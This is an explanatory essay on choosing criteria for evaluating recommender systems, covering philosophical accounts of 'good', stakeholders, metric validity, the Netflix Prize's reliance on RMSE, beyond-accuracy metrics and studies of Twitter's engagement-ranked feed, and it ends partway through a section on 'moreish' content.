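# What Is a Good Recommendation? Choosing the Criteria for Evaluating Recommender Systems

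## What it means to call a recommendation good

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items from a larger set for a person or a group. The items may be films, songs, news stories, products, loans, job openings or, for an employer, job candidates. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, which helps when people do not know what to ask for. As Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), nobody can search for news of an event they have not heard about. Most systems use patterns across users, on the principle that people who liked one thing tend to like another, and some also use features of the items themselves.

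The idea of a recommender system is slightly older than the name. In 1992 a team at the research centre Xerox PARC presented Tapestry, which let people record their reactions to documents so that others could use them to filter their own reading. In 1997 Paul Resnick and Hal Varian proposed "recommender systems" as a common label for the many projects that followed. In *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026), an essay for the Dutch centre 4TU.Ethics, Alexandru Mateescu argues that because people associate recommendations with trust and expertise, the label makes the software sound like a helpful adviser and draws attention away from its influence on what they see and want. One of his alternatives, "persuasion engine", would have prompted different questions.

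Researchers and companies test recommenders in three main ways. In offline evaluation, the evaluator hides some of the recorded ratings or clicks, has the system predict them from the rest, and measures how close the predictions came. In a user study, people look at recommendations and answer questions about them. A live experiment, or A/B test, gives different versions of the system to different users of a working service and compares the results. According to Stray and colleagues' account of industry practice, companies often run an offline test, then an A/B test on a small group, then a gradual release. All these methods can show that one version scores higher than another, but they don't settle whether a higher score is desirable.

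### A question the field rarely asks

Jannach and Adomavicius wrote in *Recommendations with a Purpose* (2016) that recommender research seldom asks explicitly what makes a recommender system, or a recommendation, good. Going by the field's habits, they remarked, a good system seems to be one with a low RMSE (root mean squared error, a measure of how far predicted ratings fall from the real ones) or a good score on whatever other metric the researchers have picked. Most of the recent papers they examined used some measure of accuracy.

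They acknowledged that shared tasks and metrics gave researchers a common language, a clear set of problems and a way to compare results, but objected that a standard task simplifies real situations too much. On a film website, "find good items" may stand for an enjoyable evening for the user, or for more activity on the site for the platform operator, the organisation that runs the recommender. More viewing does not necessarily mean more satisfaction, and a higher score for ranking accuracy guarantees neither. Their list has nineteen purposes, including reminding shoppers of things they buy regularly, helping a group agree, and giving the impression that a website is constantly changing. When nobody has argued that accuracy suits the purpose at hand, it is a default criterion, a standard of quality that people adopt because it is customary or easy to compute.

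Nine years later, Adomavicius took the question up again with Burke and other colleagues. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), they ask: "What is a good recommendation (in a given context)?" They credit the remark that people rarely ask this question to a handbook chapter by Jannach and Markus Zanker, not to the 2016 paper. The words in brackets are new. They matter because two music playlist services may look alike on the screen but affect different people in different ways, and the law that binds a recommender in one country may not exist in another. Burke and colleagues therefore look for the answer in the values that each affected group brings to the recommendations. They also call the question "normative", a term from philosophy, where scholars have examined the word "good" more closely than computer scientists usually do.

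### How the word "good" works

A descriptive claim is about what is the case, while a normative claim is about what ought to be or what is good. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson opens *Normativity* (2008) with examples of both. "E is a tennis player" and "F is a toaster" are descriptive, while "E is a good tennis player" and "F is a good toaster" are normative. Calling a toaster good is not a moral judgment, so normative claims include more than moral ones. The claim that a recommender's predictions are off by half a star on average is descriptive. The claims that it is a good recommender and that a company ought to use it are normative.

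Much of twentieth-century moral philosophy worried that no reasoning can cross the gap between facts and values, which would mean that measurements could never show a recommendation to be good. In *Goodness and Advice*, lectures she gave at Princeton in 1999, Thomson argues that the gap looks so wide because philosophers ask about goodness in the abstract. It narrows when the question is about a particular kind of thing, such as a fountain pen. A good fountain pen serves the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens, so it does not leak, holds enough ink for several pages and has a nib smooth enough not to tear the paper. Anyone can find out whether a given pen meets these criteria. A recommender is harder to judge, partly because its effects are difficult to measure, but also because the user, the operator and the advertiser want it for different purposes.

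In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguishes two sorts of adjective. He calls "red" predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car". One person could see from afar that the thing is red, a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes could see that it is a car, and together they would know that it is a red car. They could not discover that it is a good car by pooling information in this way, because "good" is attributive, like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, and a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind, such as a car.

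The standard for calling something good therefore depends on the noun. Calling someone a good burglar describes him without implying approval. A chess move is a human act, but Geach notes that a good chess move need not be a good human act. Similarly, a recommender's output is a prediction about a person, often a piece of advice, and sometimes an advertisement, so a recommendation can be a good prediction without being a good recommendation. Mateescu's point about the label also applies here, since calling a ranked feed a set of recommendations invites people to hold it to the standards of advice.

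Thomson accepts Geach's argument and widens it. Many ways of being good do not involve being a good member of some kind, such as being good for England, good with children, or good for use in making cheesecake. Thomson therefore holds that people who call a thing good always mean that it is good in some respect, which their listeners can identify from the context. If Smith, choosing a tennis team, says of Alfred "he's good", while Jones, choosing a chess team, says "he's bad", both may be right. A listener who does not know which team each is choosing does not know what either has claimed. Saying that Alfred is good in some respect or other does not help, because that is true of practically everything.

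Some philosophers disagree with Thomson. In *Thomson on Goodness*, Lenman (2018) objects that when he calls it a good thing that two kind people are happily married, he does not mean only that it is good for them. He also holds that the Holocaust was bad in a sense that goes beyond its being bad for its victims. In *Good in a Respect*, Dancy (2021) challenges the notion in his title, on which Thomson relies. He considers every explanation he knows of how something could be good in a respect but perhaps not good overall, and finds that none works. Evaluators of recommenders do not need to settle much of this dispute. They need only the point that calling something "good" without qualification does not tell anyone which standard the speaker is applying. Lenman could accept that, since he grants that there are many ways of being good. But if his objection is right, even a complete list of who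 gained and who lost from a recommendation may leave out part of what was wrong with it.

### One advertisement, several verdicts

Suppose the recommender on a website that advertises loans picks out a user who is behind on her rent. It shows her an offer at a ruinous interest rate on the day when she is most likely to accept, and she does. The advertisement was good at its job, as Geach's good burglar is good at burglary. The choice was an excellent prediction. It was also good for the platform operator, which earns a fee on every signed contract, and for the lender as long as she keeps paying. But it was bad for her, and it was morally bad because two companies knowingly profited from her trouble.

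None of these verdicts contradicts another. An engineer who reports a high acceptance rate and a debt counsellor who calls the advertisement a disgrace may agree on every fact. They are judging it in different respects, so the engineer's number, however carefully computed, doesn't answer the counsellor's complaint.

Thomson gives a reason not to settle the matter by adding up gains and losses. Suppose that one person could profit a great deal by causing another a small loss, and that nobody else would notice. In her view, the mere fact that the gain is larger than the loss does not count in favour of doing it at all. If she is right, the operator cannot defend the loan advertisement by showing that its fee and the lender's interest exceed the borrower's loss.

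### Good for whom

The borrower, the lender and the operator are all stakeholders. A stakeholder is anyone who shapes the recommendations or is affected by them, including people who never use the system. Burke and colleagues distinguish six types.

| Stakeholder | Who they are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The people who receive the recommendations | Listeners on a music streaming service |
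| Item providers | Whoever makes or supplies the items | Performing artists and record labels |
| Upstream stakeholders | People with a stake in the items who do not supply them directly | Songwriters, who may earn royalties when a song plays |
| Downstream stakeholders | People who feel the effects of what users choose | Concert venues where recommended artists might play |
| Platform operator | The organisation that runs the recommender | The streaming company |
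| Third parties | Outsiders with an interest in how the system works | An agency that polices discrimination in hiring, where the items are jobs |

Downstream stakeholders are easy to forget, but in some settings they matter most. When a system suggests children's books to teachers, the teacher is the user and the child reads the book. The teacher's clicks may be weak evidence of whether the child enjoyed it.

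A multistakeholder evaluation judges how good recommendations are for several of these groups. It does not oblige the operator to change anything, since an outsider can audit a system for its effect on songwriters even if its designers never considered them. The groups' interests can also conflict. In Burke and colleagues' hypothetical streaming service, the operator earns more by favouring popular artists, which hurts little-known artists trying to build an audience.

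The word "provider" has different meanings in this literature. In the 2016 paper by Jannach and Adomavicius, it means the company that runs the recommender, whose goals are profit, revenue and growth. In the 2025 paper, it means the musician, label or other party that supplies the items. A reader who assumes the two papers use the word in the same way will confuse the interests of a streaming company with those of the artists on it, which are often opposed. The terms "platform operator" and "item provider" distinguish the two.

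### From a value to a number

People usually begin with a value rather than a metric. A value is a general standard for judging actions or outcomes, such as fairness or enjoyment. A goal makes the value specific to one application. For a music service, fairness might become helping new artists find listeners. A metric is a number that shows how far the service has met the goal, which here might be the share of listening time that goes to artists in their first year. Operationalisation means turning a value or goal into something measurable.

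Jannach and Adomavicius describe a similar hierarchy of four levels, using the example of an online music service that sells subscriptions. The first level is an overarching goal, here to raise revenue by making customers more loyal over the long term. The second is the recommender's purpose, which is to get as many subscribers as possible to renew each month by keeping them active and helping them discover new artists. That purpose leads to the third level, a task that an algorithm can attempt, which is to find artists the user probably does not know but who fit the user's taste. The fourth level is the metrics, which for this task might cover how well the suggestions match the user's preferences, how novel and how surprising they are, and how many people renew in an A/B test.

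Each step from the goal down to the metric rests on a guess. People may renew their subscriptions because they discover new artists, or they may renew out of inertia. An artist missing from a user's listening history may be new to her, or she may have grown tired of him years ago on another service. If any of these guesses is wrong, the metric can keep improving while the goal gets no nearer. For this reason, Jannach and Adomavicius want researchers to check any new metric against user studies or live tests. They doubt even some common metrics. A standard measure of a list's diversity is the average difference between its items, but it is often unclear whether that average reflects anything users care about.

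The two upper levels of the framework have separate columns for users, with happiness, satisfaction and knowledge, and for operators, with profit and growth. The columns merge at the two lower levels because the same tasks and metrics serve both parties, so an evaluator cannot tell from the metric alone whose purpose it serves. This matters in a second example, an online shop that wants more profit. The purpose of its recommender is to lure customers towards items with high margins, and its task is to find such items that still match their tastes reasonably well. Customers may assume that the suggestions are the most relevant or most popular products, and therefore safe choices, and keep making worse purchases than they would have made otherwise.

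The paper proposes that the shop strike a "delicate balance" between profit and the loss of accuracy, and warns that dissatisfied customers are a danger in the long run. This is sound commercial advice, but it treats the customers' mistaken belief as a business risk to limit and does not address whether the shop may exploit that belief at all. The four levels help an evaluator trace a metric back to the goal behind it, but they give no grounds for accepting that goal.

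### Whether the number measures the right thing

Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what its designers mean it to measure. Stray and colleagues give the example of "safety" on a social media platform, in particular protecting users from hate speech. Almost everyone favours safety in general terms, but to measure it, someone has to define hate speech exactly, and experts still disagree about the definition. Every definition also has unwelcome side effects. A broad one may include people who quote an insult to complain about it, while a narrow one may miss coded insults. Safety also conflicts with free expression, so choosing a definition also means deciding how much of one value the platform will give up for the other.

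Suppose that the operator picks a definition of safety, pays people to label posts by it, trains a classifier on their labels and tracks the share of views that go to flagged posts. Stray and colleagues borrow several tests from the social sciences that can help judge whether a fall in that share is a gain in safety. A metric has face validity if it is merely plausible. It has content validity if it covers all relevant parts of the concept, but this one leaves out threats in private messages. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other accepted measures, such as a survey of how safe users feel, and discriminant validity if it captures something that existing metrics do not. Reliability is separate from validity, because the labellers may agree perfectly and still be applying a poor definition.

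A metric can also lose validity once people base important decisions on it, because they start to try to improve the number rather than what it measures, as teachers do when they teach to the test. This is called Goodhart's law. A metric may be valid for some people and misleading for others. If older users read more slowly than younger ones, reading time overstates how much older users liked an article.

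None of these tests can show that a goal is worth having. The online shop could measure its sales of high-margin items with perfect validity, but it would need a different kind of argument to show that selling them is the right goal.

### Normative thinking

The organisers of NORMalize, a workshop series on recommender systems that began in 2023, call that sort of argument normative thinking. *NORMalize* (Vrijenhoek, Michiels and colleagues, 2023), citing Thomson's *Normativity*, defines it as reflecting on what a system should be instead of what it currently is or puts out. This includes identifying the relevant values, working out how they would show in the recommendations, finding where they conflict, and justifying why some should take priority.

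Participants at the first workshop practised on services such as YouTube and Spotify. Each member of a group spoke for one stakeholder, and the group had a hundred points to divide among the values that had come up. Dividing points forces people to choose between values, which listing them does not. But the final split only records where a group ended up, and different participants might have divided the points differently. Only reasons could show that one split is better than another, so a scoring exercise can't supply the justification that is part of the definition.

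Normative thinking may also lead to the conclusion that a recommender is not needed. *Report on NORMalize* (Starke, Vrijenhoek and colleagues, 2024) describes the second workshop, where the organisers proposed, as a provocation, that nobody needs personalised recommenders. Participants observed that some news ought to reach everyone, which favours a front page that editors choose, but that personalisation can bring up regional stories that would never make it onto that page. The organisers concluded that anyone who builds a recommender should ask whether a system without personalisation would serve the need better. An evaluation that only compares personalised algorithms with each other leaves out that option.

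Calling a recommender good raises three questions: in what respect is it good, for whom, and who decides? Thomson argues that whatever is good must be good in some respect, and a recommender has many stakeholders it could be good for. The third question is about authority, and it needs to be asked separately because a company might choose the same criteria its users would have chosen without giving them a say.

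According to *Recommending With, Not For*, the development team and business units at most companies today set the goals for recommendations and have the final say in evaluating them, even when they have carefully researched what users want. Stray and colleagues think this bears on the metrics themselves. Two metrics may track the same outcome equally well and still not be interchangeable if the people affected by the results accept the process behind only one of them.

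## The Netflix Prize: good as accurately predicted

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post, and its website recommended films using a system called Cinematch, which predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. On 2 October that year the company opened a contest with a grand prize of one million dollars for cutting Cinematch's prediction error by at least 10%. For almost three years, thousands of teams worked to the same definition of a better recommender, one that predicted ratings more accurately.

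### How the contest worked

Netflix (2006) supplied more than 100 million ratings that over 480,000 anonymous customers gave to nearly 18,000 films between October 1998 and December 2005. For another 2.8 million customer-film pairs, it supplied the date of the rating but withheld the number of stars, which contestants had to predict. Netflix randomly divided these pairs into a "quiz" set and a "test" set. It published teams' scores on the quiz set so that they could see their standing, but kept their scores on the test set secret and used them to choose the winner. Contestants did not know which pairs were in which set, so they could not win by tuning their predictions to the public scoreboard.

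The score was the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For N predictions p₁ to p_N and the actual ratings r₁ to r_N, the formula is:

RMSE = √[ ((p₁ − r₁)² + (p₂ − r₂)² + … + (p_N − r_N)²) / N ]

Perfect predictions score zero. Squaring makes one error of two stars count as much as four errors of one star. The square root converts the average back into units of stars.

Predicting each film's average rating for everyone gives an RMSE of 1.0540 on the quiz set, according to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*. Cinematch scored 0.9514 there and 0.9525 on the test set, so a team needed 0.8572 or less on the test set to qualify for the grand prize. The judges only had to verify that a team's code could have produced its predictions, and no one had to decide whether a list of recommended films was any good.

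BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team of former rivals, won with a July 2009 entry that improved on Cinematch by 10.06%, with an RMSE of about 0.8567. Another team submitted a matching result 20 minutes later. That September, Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported Netflix's claim that the improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction with its recommendations, although the contest had not measured satisfaction.

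### What Netflix did with the results

A year into the contest, the Korbell team won a $50,000 progress prize for an improvement of 8.43%. Its entry combined 107 algorithms and took more than 2,000 hours of work. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside Netflix, describes how the company's engineers picked out the two best algorithms. One was matrix factorisation, which describes every film and every customer by a short list of numbers learned from the ratings and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. A blend of the two reached an RMSE of 0.88, achieving most of the gain from all 107. The engineers adapted both algorithms to handle five billion ratings instead of 100 million and to take in new ratings as they arrived, then put them into service.

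The entry that won the million-dollar prize blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company was also less interested in predicting ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that in the DVD business a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Once members streamed films, Netflix could record what they watched, on which device and at what time of day, as well as which recommendations they ignored. It found better ways to help people choose than focusing on films with high predicted ratings. Netflix later announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that it was replacing five-star ratings, which contestants had worked to predict, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

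Amatriain calls RMSE a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easier to evaluate than the real question of how to improve its recommendations. Netflix could drop RMSE when its business changed, but researchers who had adopted the metric had no business from which to learn when it had stopped being useful.

### A lower error and a worse list

A recommender usually shows people a short list, so they care about which items it ranks highest. Suppose a customer would give six films the ratings in the second column of this table, and two systems try to predict those ratings.

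| Film | Her rating | System X predicts | System Y predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| D | 3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| E | 3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| F | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

System X misses film A by 0.5 and films B to E by 0.6 each, and gets F exactly right. Its squared errors total 1.69, so its RMSE is √(1.69/6), or 0.53. System Y is one star too low on every film, so its RMSE is 1.00, and X would easily win the contest. But X's top three are A, D and E, which she would rate 5, 3 and 3, while Y's are A, B and C, which she would rate 5, 4 and 4. Y keeps the films in the right order because its error is the same for each one, while X's smaller errors put D and E above B and C.

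*Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) gives the general reason, which is that users care about mistakes near the top of the list, but an average error gives the same weight to mistakes about products they would never consider. According to the paper, such metrics do suit a site that shows the predicted rating next to each product. Netflix did this, so Y would have shown its users too low a rating for every film.

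Many researchers have since switched to metrics that score the list itself. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user likes, and recall is the share of the items she likes that appear on the list. If liking a film means giving it at least four stars, X's top three have a precision of one third and Y's have a precision of one. A third common metric, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit for a liked item the higher it appears, then divides the total by the total for the best possible order.

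An average can also hide large errors on particular films. After the contest, Tom Slee downloaded the winning predictions and, in the blog post *Netflix Prize* (2009), plotted the remaining error for each film. The comedy *Napoleon Dynamite* had 116,362 ratings. Its RMSE was 1.1934, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings, so the contest had done little for people who wanted to know whether they would like it.

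### Why accuracy became the default

Researchers measured accuracy long before Netflix offered money for it, but inconsistently. In 2004, Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues complained in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* that people had evaluated recommenders in "many, often incomparable, ways". With a shared dataset and metric, a student and a company laboratory could compare their results directly, and anyone who doubted a score could recompute it.

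The alternatives take a long time and require many users. Netflix runs its A/B tests for two to six months. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculate that if half the members in a test keep their subscriptions, the company needs about two million people in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points. Few university researchers have access to a service of that size. Even Netflix uses offline tests to narrow down the candidates, and may compare a hundred variants of one algorithm on old data before showing any to members.

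The contest also drew in outsiders such as Simon Funk, who described in a blog post a practical way to do matrix factorisation on very large datasets. Accuracy also has merits beyond convenience. A star rating is the customer's own verdict on a film, and a system that cannot predict which films she will like is unlikely to help her much in other ways. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* (Jannach and Bauer, 2020) criticises the field's reliance on accuracy but still calls confident prediction of relevance an important ingredient of any successful recommender.

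The pursuit of very small gains is harder to defend. Wikipedia reports a claim that a 1% improvement in RMSE significantly changes a user's ten highest-ranked films, but the new list isn't necessarily better. People also rate inconsistently, which limits how accurate predictions can be. Researchers call this limit the "magic barrier", and Amatriain notes that it lay fairly close to the prize threshold. RMSE also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) describes Amatriain's 2011 objection that ratings only put films in order. Four stars is better than three, but the step between them may not equal the step from one to two.

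### Accurate recommendations that help nobody

Some researchers argued even before the contest began that the field had the wrong target. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006), in *Being accurate is not enough*, called the narrow focus on accuracy "misguided" and even "detrimental to the field", because the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful ones. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a grocery shop that recommends bananas. The recommendation will nearly always be right, since almost everybody buys them, but the shopper did not need it. *A Survey Paper on Recommender Systems* (2010) describes a travel agency that recommends places the customer has already visited. Jannach and Bauer consider the problem from the seller's side. If a customer would have bought the product anyway, a perfect prediction earns the shop nothing, and it may displace a recommendation that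 would have led to an extra sale.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference. They worried about lists on which every book was by the same author, such as five Hermann Hesse novels for someone who had bought several. Their method takes an algorithm's fifty highest-ranked books and keeps the first. It then fills each of the next nine places by weighing a book's original rank against how different it is from the books already chosen. The more weight they gave to difference, the lower the lists scored on precision and recall.

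They then asked 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a book-exchange community, to judge a list of ten books. Some lists came from a user-based algorithm, which looks for people with similar tastes, and others from an item-based one, which looks for books that appeal to the same people. With the item-based algorithm, satisfaction with the whole list rose until difference had a weight of about 40% and then fell, although people liked the individual books less on average than those on the undiversified list. At that weight, typically no more than three of the ten books had changed. With the user-based algorithm, diversification had no measurable effect on satisfaction.

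This is decent evidence that a list can be better than its accuracy score suggests, but it doesn't show that variety helps in general. The rise and fall in satisfaction appeared with only one of the two algorithms, and it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

### Tests that reward finding what people already found

Another objection is that Netflix withheld only ratings of films that customers had chosen to rate. A contestant's system might have found an obscure thriller that a customer would have loved, but if she had never come across it, there was no rating to test the prediction against. Ranking metrics can make this worse. In a typical test, recommending the thriller counts as a mistake because it is missing from her record, while recommending a blockbuster she found through a cinema poster counts as a success.

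Said and colleagues therefore object that offline tests measure how well a system finds items people have already found, when a recommender should help them find better ones. Statistical corrections can adjust for which items the previous recommender showed, but they cannot establish whether a user would have liked an item she never saw.

Netflix's offline tests assume that members would have watched the same things if a new algorithm had made the recommendations. An algorithm that recommends very different titles therefore tends to score poorly, since members had little chance to play them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that these tests do not predict the results of A/B tests as well as they would like, and that the company relies on them "for lack of a better option". Jannach and Bauer cite seven other studies in which offline results were a poor guide to how well an algorithm worked in practice.

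### The McNamara fallacy

Jannach and Bauer think recommender research has fallen into the McNamara fallacy, the habit of making decisions solely on quantitative measures that are easy to take. The name refers to Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, who is said to have relied too heavily on such measures during the Vietnam War. Jannach and Bauer do not deny that accuracy and complex models have value, but they object to treating accuracy as sufficient just because it is easy to compute. Of the 117 recommender papers they examined from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92% relied exclusively on offline experiments. Almost three in four papers at RecSys, the field's own conference, did the same.

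In 2012, Netflix employees helped to organise a workshop called "Beyond RMSE". *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation* (Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, 2012) recorded a general consensus that RMSE was an inadequate proxy for user satisfaction. Four years later, Jannach and Adomavicius reviewed 63 long papers from the two most recent RecSys conferences. About 85% used at least one accuracy measure, about 20% tried to improve diversity, novelty or a similar quality, and about 20% looked at business measures such as click-through rates.

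Newer surveys suggest that researchers have changed which metrics they use but still mostly measure accuracy. Said and colleagues cite a review which found that, even among papers specifically about evaluation, published from 2017 to 2022, 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025) found that 73% of the systems it surveyed had been tested with recall and 49% with precision, but few had been tested for anything beyond accuracy. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that nDCG and recall were the most common metrics, and that measures of diversity or fairness appeared only sporadically.

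Peer review may help sustain the habit. Said and colleagues report that reviewers have objected to studies of people or of evaluation because the studies did not improve an algorithm.

### Whether more metrics would help

Researchers call the usual additions "beyond-accuracy" metrics. Besides diversity, they include novelty (how unfamiliar the items are to the user) and serendipity (how much the items both surprise and please the user). These metrics can reveal faults that accuracy doesn't measure, such as the lack of diversity in the list of five Hesse novels.

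But a higher score is not always better. Netflix measures how evenly viewing is spread across its catalogue, and personalised recommendations spread it considerably more evenly. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt do not find that convincing by itself, because completely random recommendations might spread viewing even more evenly. More diversity or novelty is not always better either, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough. Jannach and Adomavicius observed in 2016 that nobody clearly understood how much diversity was desirable in a given domain, or how much accuracy was worth giving up for it.

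Ziegler and colleagues looked for the right amount of diversity by asking readers how satisfied they were. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting for a book service, but it makes satisfaction the criterion and diversity a means to it. The result gives no reason to diversify a news feed, where the argument might be about democracy rather than enjoyment, or to diversify recommendations for someone who only wants the next volume in a series.

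The new metrics also have to measure the right thing. Ziegler and colleagues used Amazon's subject categories to decide how similar two books were, and some of those categories sorted authors by the first letter of their surname. Books by two science fiction writers could therefore count as more similar because both surnames began with G. Researchers seldom check such measures with users. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on lists that reflect the mix of a user's interests, one attempt to go beyond accuracy. It reports that 88% of the studies were offline and only 8% included a user study.

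Reporting several scores is still an improvement, because it shows whether other qualities declined as accuracy improved. But if one system is more accurate and another more diverse, we cannot tell which is better from the scores alone. Someone has to say how much each quality matters in that application, and why. A researcher who adds diversity and novelty to a results table without giving such reasons is still choosing criteria by default.

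Some choices do not appear in the table. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) starts from an explicitly normative position and sets out conditions under which a system should recommend more cautiously or not at all. Recommending nothing gives a recall of zero, so it always counts as a failure by that metric.

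## Twitter's feed: what people click and what they say they want

The star ratings that Netflix's contestants predicted were customers' own verdicts on films. Social media users rarely rate what they read, so platforms learn mostly from engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. The companies want to keep people entertained so that they stay and see advertisements, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal doesn't help them decide which post to show a particular person at a particular moment. They therefore need a stand-in that software can calculate for every post. For this, in April 2023, Twitter (now called X) used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

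A platform that ranks posts this way relies on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. Twitter took some account of these too. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter's published formula gave a high weight to the chance that a user would mark a tweet as "not interested". But engagement dominated, and Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether the resulting feed was the one users said they wanted.

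### Comparing two feeds, tweet by tweet

Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty people. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant, while covering the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. This reverse-chronological timeline was the baseline because it reflects whom people chose to follow but not Twitter's predictions of what they would react to.

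Participants then read both sets of tweets, mixed in random order. They marked the political ones and, for each, said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about both sides. For every tweet they rated the author's happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, and then their own. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

The table shows how the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological timeline.

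| What participants rated | Difference in the engagement timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
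| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, people liked the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose very slightly better than the newest tweets, but they liked its choice of political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that people return to services that put them in a good mood. It did make readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

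These differences are modest and were measured at one moment in time, and participants had to consider every tweet, including those they would normally scroll past. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. Using the chronological timeline as the baseline may hide some of the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over the years it shapes that timeline too.

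A newer study measured personal values, such as caring and tradition, which are deeper commitments than the wish to see a tweet. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with those expressed in their feeds. On a scale from 1 (the same priorities) to −1 (the reverse), posts from accounts people followed scored 0.30 on average. The values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

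Replies may be the reason. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who argues with posts she detests may receive more of them. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Still, the contrast between likes and replies is a reason not to treat all engagement as the same kind of evidence.

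### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also built a hypothetical timeline for each participant, ranked by the participant's own answers about roughly twenty tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, and contained less political hostility.

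The timeline based on people's own choices was less partisan than Twitter's selection, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

The researchers tried a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. It greatly reduced hostile content and did not raise readers' exposure to their own side. However, the preference for civility came from the researchers, and it affected the ranking wherever users' answers left tweets tied. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if there had been more of them.

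### When more use means less benefit

Twitter's users spent more time on a feed they barely preferred. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain mathematically how this can happen. They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, while she hopes he will take it away.

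In their model, a user views items one after another, and two sides of her decide when she stops. Her reflective side gets an average benefit v from each item while she is interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Her impulsive side ignores all of this, and with probability p, an item makes her view the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Once she has lost interest, she gets no benefit from further items but still gives up W for each one.

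The averages for one session are:

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the period when she is interested, and the second covers the period when she stays only on impulse. Her reflective side can foresee the average result, and if the net benefit would be negative, she does not open the app.

Suppose each item is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and her time is worth 1 per item. The operator starts with the feed in the first row of this table and tries several changes.

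| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Most moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

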